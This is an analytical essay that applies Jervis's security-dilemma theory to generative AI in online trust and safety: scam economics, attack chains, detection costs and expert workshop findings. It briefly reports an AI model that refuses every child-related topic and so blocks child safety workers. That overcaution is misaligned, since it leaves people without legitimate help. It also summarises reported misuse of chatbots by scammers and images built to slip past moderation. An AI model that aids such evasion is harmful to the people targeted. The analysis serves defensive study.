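# Generative AI and the Balance Between Attackers and Defenders in Online Trust and Safety

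## Jervis's theory of attack and defence

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio, video or computer code on request. It has made some kinds of online abuse much easier. A scammer can write to strangers in languages the scammer doesn't speak, and a teenager can fake a nude photograph of a classmate without learning to use Photoshop. But the same software can also read, sort and judge content, which makes it easier for online services to check what their users post, so it isn't obvious which side gains. Political scientists have long argued over a version of this question about armies and fleets, and the classic treatment is Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978).

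Online, the defenders work in trust and safety, the field concerned with keeping online services free of abuse through rules, detection, human review, investigation and user support. For *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*, Shulruff and Menking (2026) interviewed 47 professionals who do this work for technology companies. They point out that the work extends well beyond social media to marketplaces, dating apps and smart-home devices, and that most of the professionals are not content moderators.

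Two older tools, hash matching and classifiers, do much of the detection. In hash matching, a program computes a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of each uploaded file, and the service compares it with a shared list of fingerprints of known abusive files. This is fast, but it finds only files already on the list or close copies of them. A classifier is a program that estimates whether an item breaks a rule, including items never seen before. Its developers train it on examples that human reviewers have labelled, for instance as "abusive" or "not abusive", and it learns to approximate the reviewers' decisions. Classifiers make two kinds of error. A false positive is an innocent item or user flagged as harmful, and a false negative is harmful material that the classifier misses. *Common Automation Models*, a chapter in the training curriculum of the Trust & Safety Professional Association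 (TSPA), gives an example of a false positive in which Facebook's software mistook pictures of onions for naked bodies.

People in the field already talk about generative AI in military terms. Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape*, held workshops with 43 experts on child safety, elections, harassment, scams and violent extremism. Experts in every area thought the technology strengthened both attackers and defenders. "They get better, we get better," one scam specialist said. "And the arms race keeps progressing." These are expectations rather than measurements, and the last workshop took place in January 2025, several generations of models ago. But there is a theory of arms races, and it gives conditions under which a race speeds up, settles down or never starts.

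### The security dilemma

Jervis starts from the fact that no authority stands above states to make and enforce law. He uses a story from Rousseau to explain why governments that are all content with existing borders may still arm against one another. A group of hunters can trap a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter would most like to share the stag, then to catch a rabbit while the others wait, then for everyone to chase rabbits, and least of all to stay at his post after someone else has left. Each hunter therefore does best to stay if he believes the rest will, but one who voices doubts gives the others a reason to leave first. For states, the stag is mutual disarmament, and the worst outcome is to be disarmed among armed neighbours.

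States also face a problem that hunters don't, called the security dilemma, in which many of the things a government does to make its own country safer make other countries less safe. The problem rarely arises in private life, where a householder can put bars on the windows or move to a safer street without threatening anyone. Before the First World War, Britain depended on imports and needed a navy large enough to keep the sea lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid other countries' coasts, stop their trade and cut off their colonies. When Germany built a fleet of its own, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, complained that the risk was one-sided, since a superior German fleet would open Britain to the German army, while no British naval victory could bring anyone nearer to Berlin. Jervis thinks Grey was half right, because the German fleet was aimed at Britain, but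 the British overlooked the threat that their own navy had always posed to German trade and colonies.

Leaders who don't understand the dilemma make it worse. In the Senate hearings on the NATO treaty in 1949, Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which only burglars need to fear, and Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed. A leader who reasons this way will take an objection to his weapons as proof that the objector is planning an attack. The opposite mistake is at least as harmful. British governments of the 1930s were convinced that the First World War had been a needless accident, and they treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. Jervis writes that the resulting policy "helped destroy Europe."

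Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables: whether attack or defence has the advantage, and whether anyone can tell offensive weapons and policies from defensive ones.

### What defence costs, and whether it pays to strike first

In Jervis's theory, attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to defend one's own. He splits this into two questions. The first is how many dollars a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar the other side spends on forces that could attack it. The second is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to attack or to wait.

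In Jervis's theory, the course of an arms race depends on how much a country must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on arms. Suppose this cost ratio is 0.5. If one country adds $100 million of arms, its neighbour can restore its old level of security by spending $50 million. If that frightens the first country, it can respond with $25 million, and so on. Total spending, including the original $100 million, never exceeds $200 million. If the ratio is 1.5, the same $100 million draws a reply of $150 million, then $225 million, then about $338 million, and the amounts keep growing. The figures are invented, but they follow Jervis's reasoning that when defence is the cheaper side, each reaction is smaller than the move that provoked it, and the two countries settle into a stable balance. Jervis adds that leaders must have reasonable ideas of how much safety they need, because a government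 that wants an enormous margin can keep a race going at almost any ratio.

Whether striking first gives an advantage matters in a crisis, when neither side has time to build up its forces. *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (Van Evera, 1998) gives the example of a surprise attack that turns a one-to-two disadvantage into a two-to-one advantage. If an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to conquer, the surprise achieves very little, since neither side could overrun the other before it or after it. If one and a half times is enough, the surprise decides the war. Each side can work this out and knows that the other can too, so each has reason to strike first. Jervis sees the same trap when, in a dark alley, a policeman meets a suspect who seems to be holding a weapon.

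The answers to the two questions usually agree, because a cheap and effective attack is also one worth launching early, but they can differ. Bombers parked on an open airfield give their owner a strong reason to use them before the enemy destroys them, whatever they cost. A missile that the enemy can shoot down only after launch gives its owner no such reason. Jervis concludes that the danger depends on where a weapon is vulnerable, not on vulnerability itself.

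When attack has the advantage, governments expect war to be short and to benefit the winner. They form alliances in peacetime because they expect to have no time to find allies later. They can't wait for clear evidence of what a rival is building, and they become quick to read ambiguous signs as hostile, so peaceful states arm against other peaceful states by mistake. When defence has the advantage, a government that fears attack can protect itself by strengthening its defences. Several governments can do this at the same time without making each other less safe, and a small country can ensure that a large one would lose more than it gained by conquering it.

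### Geography and technology

Geography is one of the two main factors that set the balance. A defender usually fires from behind cover while the attacker crosses open ground, so anything that makes the crossing longer, slower or more exposed helps the defence. A wide river does this very well because the defender can bring every soldier up to the bank, while the attackers can get across only a few at a time. A buffer, meaning territory between two rivals that neither occupies, gives the defender time to prepare and stretches the attacker's supply lines. The British statesman Arthur Balfour valued Afghanistan for its "non-conducting" qualities. It had few roads and no railways, so Russia could not use its superior numbers to attack the British Empire through it.

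Governments can also build barriers or agree on them. Russia chose a broader railway gauge than its neighbours, which made it harder for invaders to supply their troops by rail but would also have hindered a Russian invasion. Jervis gives most credit to the naval treaties between the world wars. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States promised not to fortify its Pacific islands. Japan could still have taken the Philippines but could hardly have gone further. An American fleet would have had to cross the ocean without protected bases, losing ships to Japanese submarines and destroyers. A Japanese diplomat described the aim as "a strength insufficient for attack and adequate for defense," but the arrangement lasted only until Japan became more ambitious.

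The effect of technology on the balance between attack and defence is harder to judge, even when the prices of weapons are known. After the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, early analyses suggested that cheap guided missiles had given the advantage back to the defence. An anti-tank missile cost about $20,000 and a tank about half a million, so a defender could buy 25 missiles for the price of one tank. If missiles hit most of what their crews could see, a peaceful country could protect itself without joining an arms race. Other analysts later re-examined the war and the new weapons and doubted this conclusion. Jervis, writing five years after the war, declined to judge whether it was right.

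### Telling attack from defence

An advantage for the defence makes the security dilemma less severe, but a clear difference between offensive and defensive weapons nearly eliminates it, because a state can then protect itself without acquiring the means to threaten others. Jervis expects three benefits from such a difference, as long as defence is at least as strong as attack.

When offensive and defensive weapons can be told apart, peaceful states can recognise each other, because each can see that the others have bought only what they need for protection. They also get warning of an attack, since an aggressor must first build offensive weapons, which takes time and is hard to hide. Its neighbours can therefore keep modest forces until they see the building start. Neville Chamberlain reasoned this way in January 1939, when Mussolini told him that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain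 replied that no combination of powers could successfully attack Germany as it was, and asked what the further weapons were for. Governments can also ban offensive weapons by treaty and leave defensive ones alone. President Roosevelt proposed this to the Geneva disarmament conference in 1933, arguing that every frontier would become secure without the means of attack. Such treaties have been rare, and Jervis could name only the naval agreements and the treaty restricting defences against ballistic missiles. He suggests that states may not always want others to be safe, or that the line between the two kinds of weapon may be too hard to draw.

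It is certainly hard to tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat who sat through the disarmament talks between the wars, said that a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at." Tanks led the German breakthrough in the Ardennes in 1940, but a French armoured reserve in the right place would have been the best way to cut it off. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles to cover its advancing troops, though such missiles look purely defensive because they have to wait for enemy planes to come to them. Criminals can wear bulletproof vests as well as policemen can, and Hitler built a line of forts just as the French did. According to Churchill, the German foreign minister explained in 1936 that once the forts stopped France from marching into Germany, the countries of Central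 Europe would begin to rethink their foreign policies.

Peaceful states sometimes want offensive weapons too. Defence may cost too much, or they may have to retake ground lost in the first weeks of a war. They may also have promised to help an ally they can reach only by attacking, as France did with its allies in Eastern Europe after 1918.

Jervis still distinguishes between offensive and defensive weapons, and his test for tanks is useful. France needed tanks only because Germany had them, whereas Germany would have needed them even if France had none, because nothing else could break the French line. A weapon that an aggressor must have, and that a defender needs only to counter it, tends to be offensive. Weapons that depend on surprise also tend to be offensive, which is the reasoning behind bans on concealed knives and guns, while weapons that cannot move tend to be defensive. Many cases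 remain ambiguous, including naval and tactical air forces, and Jervis thinks nobody could have sorted Europe's armies into offensive and defensive ones for most of the period between 1871 and 1914.

### The four worlds

Putting the two variables together gives four possible situations, which Jervis calls worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors, and attacking is the best way to keep what one has. Nearest case: Europe before 1914, as its leaders saw it. | The security dilemma operates, but peaceful states can often all be safe enough at once. Nearest case: most of history. |
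| **Offensive and defensive postures differ** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. Peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors and will get warning of an attack. No historical case. | Doubly stable. Aggressors give themselves away and probably fail. Nearest case: Europe in the 1900s, if its leaders had understood their own weapons. |

No real case fits the most dangerous box completely. Even Europe before 1914 is an awkward example, because the great powers had come through several earlier crises without a war, which Jervis admits his theory can't easily explain.

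Fortifications are a good example of movement from left to right in the table. A small garrison behind strong walls can hold off a much larger army, so good forts can give a country a lot of defence for its money, though how much depends on what the attacker can use against them. The historian John Nef, whom Jervis quotes, traced how this changed in Europe. From the twelfth century to the late thirteenth, builders improved fortresses faster than attackers improved their ways of destroying them. At the end of the fifteenth century, firearms spread and the old walls lost their power to resist. Defence regained much of its advantage in the seventeenth century, especially after about 1660, and kept it until at least 1740. A prince could therefore become more or less safe without any change in his intentions.

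Forts also do well on the other axis, since a state cannot use them to invade another country. But in 1932 the Germans argued that the French forts were offensive, because forts right on a frontier can shelter an army that is gathering to cross it. States have also nearly always kept armies and mobile guns beside their forts, so their neighbours could seldom be sure what the whole arrangement was for. This is why most of history belongs in the top right box rather than the one below it.

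Jervis illustrates movement from top to bottom by comparing two ways of basing nuclear missiles. A missile in a silo on land can destroy the other side's cities in retaliation, but it can also start a war by destroying the other side's missiles in their silos. Every new missile that one country builds for its own protection therefore threatens its rival's missiles, and the rival can learn little about that country's intentions from the number it builds.

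Missiles on submarines are different. In 1978 they were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets, and, more importantly, they cannot be used to find other submarines. A country that wanted to disarm its rival at sea would have to invest in anti-submarine forces, meaning equipment to find submarines and weapons to sink them. Attack and defence therefore require different purchases. If both countries keep their missiles at sea, either can build as many as it likes without the other needing to respond, and a country can reassure its rival by not building anti-submarine weapons. This was still debated when Jervis wrote, and he raises the difficulties himself. A navy may study anti-submarine warfare just to learn how safe its own submarines are, and it needs some anti-submarine ships anyway to protect merchant shipping. Prestige is another difficulty. If governments come to believe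 that the country with more missiles will stand firmer in a confrontation, then numbers matter, and a submarine fleet becomes a means of pressure like any other. Jervis answers that such beliefs can change, and that American officials could do a lot to discourage them by calling them nonsense.

The relative cost of attack and defence also matters for nuclear missiles on land and at sea. If destroying one missile in its silo takes more than one attacking missile, a country that strikes first uses more missiles than it destroys, and two countries with land-based missiles are in the top right box. If each missile carries several warheads that can hit separate targets, one missile may destroy several, which moves the same two countries into the most dangerous box. Submarines that nobody can find put their owners in the safest box. A breakthrough in finding them would move those owners to the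 box on the left, where attack and defence still look different but attack has the advantage.

### What leaders believed in 1914 and 1939

Governments act on what they believe about the balance between attack and defence, and before both world wars their beliefs were wrong. Jervis traces the first mistake to Bismarck's wars, which had been quick, fairly cheap and decisive. European leaders assumed that the next war would be similar, so they behaved as Jervis's theory predicts when attack has the advantage. They formed semi-permanent alliances, raised their military budgets sharply whenever a rival did, and expected the winner to gain more than it lost. Once war looked likely in the summer of 1914, each side believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation and gain a lasting advantage.

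They were wrong on every point. According to Van Evera, machine guns, accurate rifles, barbed wire and trenches favoured the defender wherever an attack fell, and railways let the defender bring up reinforcements faster than the invader could. The invader could not use the same lines, since gauges differed between countries and retreating troops tore up the track. If leaders had known this beforehand, Jervis writes, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory, and each side could have done so without giving the other any more reason to strike. War might still have come, but less quickly. Once the deadlock was obvious, governments still did not negotiate, partly because they hoped for a breakthrough that would make the offensive effective again.

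Everybody understood that mines, submarines and coastal guns protected a fleet in harbour, so at the outbreak of war each navy prepared to defend itself and didn't feel the pressure to attack that the armies felt. The same governments, in the same crisis, had a more accurate belief about the balance at sea than about the balance on land. One contrast doesn't prove a theory, but Van Evera tested the argument on Europe since 1789, ancient China and the United States, and also concluded that the perceived balance has had larger effects than the real one.

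Britain and France concluded from the First World War that defence had the advantage. They expected any new war to resemble the last, so they thought it safe to keep a relaxed military posture. That would have worked if Germany had been content with its borders, but Hitler's Germany was not, and it put money and attention into finding a way around the stalemate of the last war. In 1939 the armies on the Western Front took up defensive positions. The Allies might have succeeded if they had attacked while the German army was busy in Poland, but they believed so strongly in defence that they never seriously considered it. Three months into the war, the French prime minister described the front as a "deadlock" between two forces of equal strength, where whichever side attacked would suffer enormous casualties. Almost everyone except Hitler agreed with him. The Allies planned to let shortages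 wear Germany down over several years, but German tanks came through the Ardennes the following spring.

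## Applying the theory to online platforms

Jervis wrote about governments, and parts of his theory depend on how governments behave. His question about cost applies to online platforms with little change, because platforms and the people who abuse them have limited budgets and react to each other. His question about telling attack from defence also applies, but it becomes several separate questions. His explanation of how peaceful neighbours become enemies mostly does not apply, because scammers are hostile from the start.

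### Defining the balance

Later writers tried to quantify the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack compared with defending. Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, measures it by how much a state must invest in offence to offset an adversary's investment in defence. If an attacker must spend $3 to overcome each $1 of defence, the balance is 3:1, and a higher ratio is better for the defender. The cost ratio in Jervis's arms race is the inverse, the defender's spending for each dollar of the attacker's, so a balance of 3:1 is a cost ratio of about 0.33. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, also specify the attacker's aim. They compare the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed.

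The ratio depends on the attacker's aim. Getting ten thousand people to see a link is easier than getting one of them to transfer their savings, because the thief also has to win the victim's trust, get past the bank's checks and collect the money. The ratio also depends on who is attacking and who is defending. A state propaganda office has more resources than a teenager, and a large social network has more than a small forum. *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Slayton, 2017) concludes that it makes sense to discuss the balance only for specific operations, with specific goals, between specific adversaries. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) similarly argues that the same AI system can favour attackers in one area and defenders in another.

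Van Evera's work shows the problem with combining different balances. He found that before the Second World War Germany overestimated how much diplomacy favoured an attacker, while other powers overestimated the military strength of the defence. He let the two errors cancel out and scored the beliefs of the period as close to reality, although, as Lynn-Jones points out, virtually all of them were mistaken. A single verdict on generative AI and "online abuse" would have the same fault. If defenders lost badly on child abuse imagery and gained on spam, the two changes might appear to cancel out.

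### Objections to the theory

The political scientist Jack Levy criticised the existing definitions of the balance in 1984, and others have since criticised newer ones. Van Evera's version includes eight factors, from military technology to whether neutral countries join the stronger or the weaker side. Lynn-Jones quotes Richard Betts, another political scientist, who called this a "gross megavariable" that confuses the ease of attack with differences in power. Lynn-Jones thinks scholars should stop looking for "the" balance and accept that they have several theories with different definitions. For platforms, the narrow definition, based on money, seems the most useful, as long as nobody confuses it with wealth. A company with a thousand times a scammer's budget can stop the scam even if it has to spend $50 for every $1 the scammer spends, but the cost ratio still heavily favours the scammer.

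Measuring the ratio is harder than defining it. Lynn-Jones compares the problem to measuring inflation. The American price index tracks a basket of goods that most people don't regularly buy, and it misses improvements in quality, but it gives some idea of the trend. He imagines a yearly exercise at the US Army's training centre at Fort Irwin, California. A defending commander would get a fixed sum to spend on weapons and troops at current prices. The attacking commander would get increasing sums until the attack succeeded at a set rate, such as 70 or 90 per cent of the time. The amount the attacker needed would be that year's balance, and changes from year to year would reflect the technology on sale.

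A platform could run this test more easily than an army could, because fake accounts cost less than military equipment. It could hire testers to open accounts and send scam messages, raise their budget until 70 per cent of the attempts got through, and repeat the test each year with the latest AI tools. The result would be artificial, because hired testers aren't criminals, but if they needed less money each year, the balance would be moving toward the attacker. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) similarly examines how AI might make defenders' position better or worse than it is now. It doesn't try to settle whether attackers already have the advantage. Scholars of cyber conflict lean toward thinking they do, but haven't agreed on it.

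Slayton objects that technology explains less than people think. She grants that complicated computer systems help attackers in principle. If both sides are hunting for randomly scattered flaws in a large system, defenders are unlikely to find and fix every flaw before attackers find one they can use. Kelley and colleagues similarly describe trust and safety as a field where creating one viable attack is easier than protecting against all possible attacks. But Slayton points out that defenders can organise. They can check software for common errors before releasing it, then keep scanning and updating it. They also have complete access to their own systems, while attackers have only a limited number of ways in. She attributed most failures of cyber defence up to 2017 to bad management.

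Her main case is Stuxnet, the malicious software with which the United States and Israel sabotaged Iran's nuclear enrichment plant. By her estimate, it probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and it set the Iranian programme back by less than three months. Learning how Iranian engineers controlled the pressure in their centrifuges was more expensive than breaking into the computers, because nobody had stored that knowledge on a computer and the attackers needed human spies to get it. An attack gets more expensive as its goal gets more complicated, and that probably holds for fraud as well as sabotage.

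Slayton's analysis has two consequences for platforms. First, two companies can face the same attackers with the same technology and have very different cost ratios because one is better run. For example, a shared list of known abusive images doesn't help a company that hasn't connected its software to it. Second, a tool that can do part of the skilled labour could change the costs of either attackers or defenders, since skilled labour made up most of the cost of Stuxnet on both sides.

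Some scholars also doubt that the theory predicts anything. Several tested whether versions of the balance could explain who won battles and how often wars broke out, and concluded that they couldn't. Most supporters of the theory think nuclear weapons gave the defence an enormous advantage, because the conqueror of a nuclear power would probably not survive. Yet the United States and the Soviet Union spent the Cold War in a vigorous arms race, which the theory implies should have been unnecessary. Lynn-Jones calls the evidence mixed at best, even in this case. A cost ratio that favours defenders therefore doesn't guarantee that the fighting will stop, online or elsewhere.

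### Why scammers and platforms have no security dilemma

A security dilemma requires two parties who would leave each other alone if they both felt safe. In *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, Blagden (2021) separates "security-seeking" motives, such as a state's wish to survive, from "greedy" ones, such as a wish for more territory or prestige. Scammers are greedy in this sense. They defraud people for gain rather than out of fear of the platform, so a platform could not get them to stop by promising to be less threatening.

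Blagden also gives a reason to keep the part of the theory that deals with cost. He thinks the balance affects whether someone who already has a reason to attack expects to succeed at an acceptable cost, but doesn't create the hostility itself. This fits scammers well, and their costs can be simple to calculate.

Suppose a scammer spends $100 to message 10,000 people, and on average one of them sends back $500. The profit is $400. If the platform's filter blocks nine messages out of ten, the expected income falls to $50 and the scam loses money. Now suppose AI cuts the cost of the campaign to $20. The scam becomes profitable again, making $30, even though the filter works as well as before. To make the campaign unprofitable, the filter now has to block more than 96 per cent of the messages, up from 80 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why the cost ratio isn't the only number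 that matters. The scammer's decision depends on whether the next campaign will make money, not on what the filter cost the platform. Slayton's definition of the balance accounts for this by subtracting each side's costs from what it stands to gain.

The motives behind the arms race also differ. In Jervis's theory, governments respond to each other's weapons to recover their safety, whereas scammers respond to a new filter to recover their income. If they can't, they may give up or move to a platform with a worse filter. One company's filter can therefore increase scams on another company's platform, and measuring the results on a single platform may make the defence look more effective than it is.

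Nuclear weapons protect a country mainly through the threat of retaliation, but platforms usually cannot retaliate. They can do little more than close the attacker's accounts, go to court or call the police, and the scam experts who met with Kelley and colleagues said that scams often cross borders into places where law enforcement is weak. Defenders mostly have to make attacks fail or make them expensive. The Atlantic Council's *Learning from Cybersecurity, Preparing for Generative AI* (2023) explains one way that security teams at banks and other firms already do this, which is to warn each other about new attacks. The attacker then has less time to reuse the same tools, and has to pay for new ones or look for other targets.

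For a platform, Jervis's question about whether to strike first becomes a question about whether to act before or after the damage. Trust and safety teams have traditionally acted afterward, by removing material that users had reported. This works tolerably for a romance scam that takes weeks to reach the request for money, but badly for a fake nude photograph, which has done much of its harm once the victim's classmates have seen it.

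### Who pays for the defence

A government that neglects its army may lose its own territory, but when a platform neglects moderation, the harm falls mostly on other people, who lose money or whose children are left unprotected. Although the platform may suffer bad publicity and fines, the party that pays for the defence often doesn't bear most of the loss. Who pays for scam losses varies by country and is partly a question of law. The Atlantic Council describes the same problem in cybersecurity, where nearly all of the burden fell on end users, who were then blamed when something went wrong.

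A defence can therefore save society more than it costs and still not get built. If $1 million of extra checking would save users $5 million and the platform $200,000, the platform has a financial reason not to do it. Corsi and colleagues avoid this problem by treating society as a whole as the party that AI harms or protects. That is a sensible way to count the damage, but somebody still has to decide to fund the defence. One expert in Kelley and colleagues' workshops described child safety workloads that sometimes grew by a couple of hundred per cent a year while resources stagnated.

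The gap between who pays for defense and who is harmed also changes how beliefs affect spending. Before 1914, governments that believed in the power of attack spent more on arms because they expected to be the victims, but a company with the same belief may spend less. The Atlantic Council warns that too much talk of harms and risks can make trust and safety look like a lost cause, or simply a cost, that doesn't deserve more investment.

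### The dilemma between defenders and bystanders

The security dilemma reappears between defenders and the innocent people who use the same services. A platform that scans private messages may catch a predator, but it also reads everyone else's messages. An identity check keeps out some scammers, but also some people with good reasons to stay anonymous. Automatic removal takes down propaganda along with some of the journalism about it. In each case, a measure meant to make users safer leaves some of them less safe, much as the British navy protected Britain's trade but threatened Germany's.

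One violent extremism expert in the workshops predicted more automated detection and described their feelings about it as "Mixed!" because of the risks to privacy and human rights. A defensive measure can even hinder other defenders. Kelley and colleagues give the example of an AI model that refuses every topic related to children. This blocks some abusers but also child safety workers, who may have to turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter without the developer's controls. These models are less secure for the workers, and abusers already use them.

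The comparison with states has limits, because bystanders don't arm themselves in response as states do. They can appeal, complain, leave for another service or put up with it, and most of them have much less power than the platform. That makes a spiral of escalation less likely than it was between Britain and Germany, but it also means that a platform can harm many innocent users before anything forces it to stop.

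### Three kinds of distinguishability

Online, distinguishability (telling attack from defence) can refer to tools, to people and what they post, or to the defender's own measures.

Most AI tools can help both attackers and defenders. Corsi and colleagues note that pattern recognition can detect an intrusion into a network or help an intruder avoid detection. Lynn-Jones doesn't think the theory depends on classifying weapons as offensive or defensive, but he mentions portable bridges, which are almost purely offensive because armies need them mainly to cross rivers inside enemy territory. A few online tools are also almost purely offensive. Apps that undress people in photographs have no obvious use in protecting anyone, and neither does a model that abusers have trained on child abuse images. Companies and governments can ban tools like these without depriving defenders of much. They can't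 do the same with a general-purpose chatbot, because it uses the same skills to write a romance scammer's messages as it does to write everyone else's.

Sometimes the content alone is enough to identify an attack, since sexual images of children are illegal in nearly every country. In other cases, the same post can come from an attacker or from somebody harmless. Extremism experts told Kelley and colleagues about funny, well-made videos and memes with an extremist message, which ordinary users share because they enjoy them, perhaps without noticing what they mean. They also described landscapes in which an image generator had hidden fragments of terrorist propaganda, so that followers would recognise them and moderation software would not. Attackers have good reason to look innocent. Blagden reports the same argument about states: an aggressor may adopt a peaceful-looking posture to deceive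 others, and can later turn defensive equipment to other uses.

**Defensive measures.** Users may also be unable to tell whether a measure protects them or spies on them. Slayton describes this problem in espionage, where a country may break into a rival's network only to learn what attacks to expect. The rival can't tell that the break-in is defensive, because that depends on the intruder's intentions, not the technique. Experts in the workshops imagined several tools that would raise the same problem, such as software that infiltrates extremist groups, or an AI companion that notices a user drifting toward violence and steers them away from it. A government could use the same software on peaceful dissidents. By contrast, a program that only compares uploaded files with a list of known abuse images is fairly easy to tell from general surveillance, provided outsiders can check the list.

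### Questions for any online harm

Putting the theory and its misfits together gives seven questions that apply to any kind of online abuse:

1. What exactly does the attacker want, and who is defending against whom?
2. How much must the defender spend to offset each dollar the attacker spends, and is AI pushing that figure up or down?
3. Is the attack still worth making once the defence is in place?
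4. Can defenders act before most of the harm is done?
5. Who pays for the defence, and who bears the loss if it fails?
6. Can defenders tell harmful tools, people and content from harmless ones?
7. What does the defence do to innocent users, and can they tell that it is a defence?

A harm with good answers to all seven questions would be the online equivalent of Jervis's safest world. Good answers to only some of them can be misleading. For example, a cheap and accurate filter doesn't help much if the company that could install it has no reason to. Even a company with a strong reason to act can do little if it can't tell scammers from lonely users.

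### What the experts expected

The workshops by Kelley and colleagues, held from March 2024 to January 2025, are the broadest attempt so far to compare these matters across different harms. Ten child safety experts met in Dublin, nine scam experts in Singapore and eight experts on violent extremism in London. Two groups of eight met in San Francisco, one on election integrity and one on hate and harassment. The participants came from 15 countries and worked in civil society, industry and academia. The researchers invited them personally, some through existing connections.

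Each workshop lasted six hours. Participants described memorable experiences with generative AI and heard a short lesson on how it works. They wrote down changes they expected in their field over the next one or two years, and spent half an hour discussing how attackers might use the technology. In four of the five workshops they then wrote an optimistic story, set two years ahead, in which generative AI reduced harm. One story, set in 2026, ended with the platforms joining forces and solving online toxicity. The researchers read the transcripts, cards and stories for common themes, and wrote a short composite statement of each group's views.

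The workshops are good evidence of what experienced people worried about and hoped for in 2024, but much weaker evidence about the balance between attackers and defenders. Some of the optimism about defence comes from an exercise in which participants were asked to be optimistic. Four of the five authors work for Google, which hosted every workshop in its offices, and the participants knew of its involvement. The authors acknowledge that the design may have influenced what people said, though they think open discussion made up for it. Each subject also had only one group, so differences between the findings on scams and elections could partly reflect who was in the room, with nine people in Singapore and eight in San Francisco.

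Subject to those reservations, the most interesting result is how the groups differ. Kelley and colleagues describe three patterns, which they call disruption, acceleration and exacerbation.

The experts described the effect of generative AI on child safety as disruption. For years, a fairly small collection of abuse images, perhaps several hundred thousand, kept circulating, and platforms could recognise them by hash matching. Generative AI lets abusers produce any number of new images, which hash matching misses because they aren't on a list of known images. The experts expected this to overwhelm organisations such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house that receives platforms' reports. In Jervis's terms, the defender's cost per image was close to zero, but it rises sharply when a classifier or a person has to examine each one. The experts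 thought the whole system of defence would need rebuilding, though they also expected AI to help find and remove the new material.

The researchers saw acceleration in scams. Scammers already had a specialised industry, with some people sending spam and others creating fake accounts, and defenders were already using AI against them. The scam experts expected generative AI to reduce costs on both sides and leave the uneasy balance roughly where it was, but they also expected many more scammers and many more victims. Both expectations can be right. If attack and defence both become five times cheaper, the cost ratio doesn't change, but a scam that used to lose money may now make a profit, as in the example of the $20 campaign, so more people can be harmed even if neither side gains an advantage.

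Exacerbation applies to election integrity, where the experts thought attackers were winning before generative AI arrived. Deceptive stories were already widespread, effective remedies were few, and some attackers were governments with far more money than their opponents. AI could make false stories more convincing and more numerous, but the experts expected its effect to be fairly modest because they worried more about old problems such as propaganda and weak support from platforms. They doubted that anyone could fully automate decisions about political falsehoods. They had more hope for provenance, meaning a record or signal that shows where content came from.

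The other two groups don't fit neatly under any of these labels. The hate and harassment experts thought that AI-generated abuse might overwhelm defences that had already failed, which sounds like exacerbation. But they also thought that a model able to understand coded language and local context could transform moderation, especially in languages for which platforms have few human moderators. One of them feared that companies would let software take over the obvious cases, see that it removed the worst material for less money, and then dismiss the people who understood the rest. The violent extremism group considered recruiting, fundraising, training and planning as well as content. AI could help extremists with most of these steps, but each step also gives defenders another chance to stop them.

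## What generative AI does to the cost of attack

In the earlier example of the $20 campaign, AI made everything the scammer paid for 80 per cent cheaper. That overstates the typical saving, because attackers usually have to pay for several things, and software that produces words and pictures makes only some of them cheaper.

### The steps of an attack

An attack chain is the series of steps an attacker must complete to succeed. A romance scammer, for example, needs photographs and a life story, both adapted to the victim's language and circumstances. The scammer also needs accounts on a dating app, a way to get messages to people, and time to chat for weeks with those who reply. Finally, the scammer has to get the money past the victim's bank.

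| Step | What the attacker needs | How much generative AI helps |
|---|---|---|
| Making content | Text, pictures, voices | A lot |
| Tailoring and translating | Fluency in the target's language, some knowledge of the target | A lot |
| Obtaining accounts | Phone numbers, identities, accounts that the platform hasn't closed | A little, mostly by automating routine work |
| Delivering it | A way past spam filters and into people's feeds or inboxes | A little |
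| Holding a conversation | Many hours of staff time | Potentially a lot |
| Collecting the gain | Bank accounts, people to move money, a way past the bank's checks | Hardly at all |

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, publishes reports on people it has caught misusing its models, with examples from most of these steps. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*, scammers probably based in Cambodia used ChatGPT to translate, invent fake people and write the first messages to victims. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia. Its operators wrote some prompts by hand and left part of the conversation to an automated chatbot, a combination OpenAI considered unusual. In OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), a group running fake American and Chinese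 immigrant personas asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several social networks. Such code saves work in running accounts, but the group still has to get the accounts and keep the platforms from closing them.

Some attacks need only a few of the steps. A teenager who fakes a nude photograph of a classmate already has an account and an audience and doesn't need to collect money, so making the picture used to take almost all the effort.

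### When an attack pays

An attempt is worth making if the success rate *p* multiplied by the gain from each success *G* is more than the cost per attempt *c*. The attacker breaks even when *p* = *c*/*G*.

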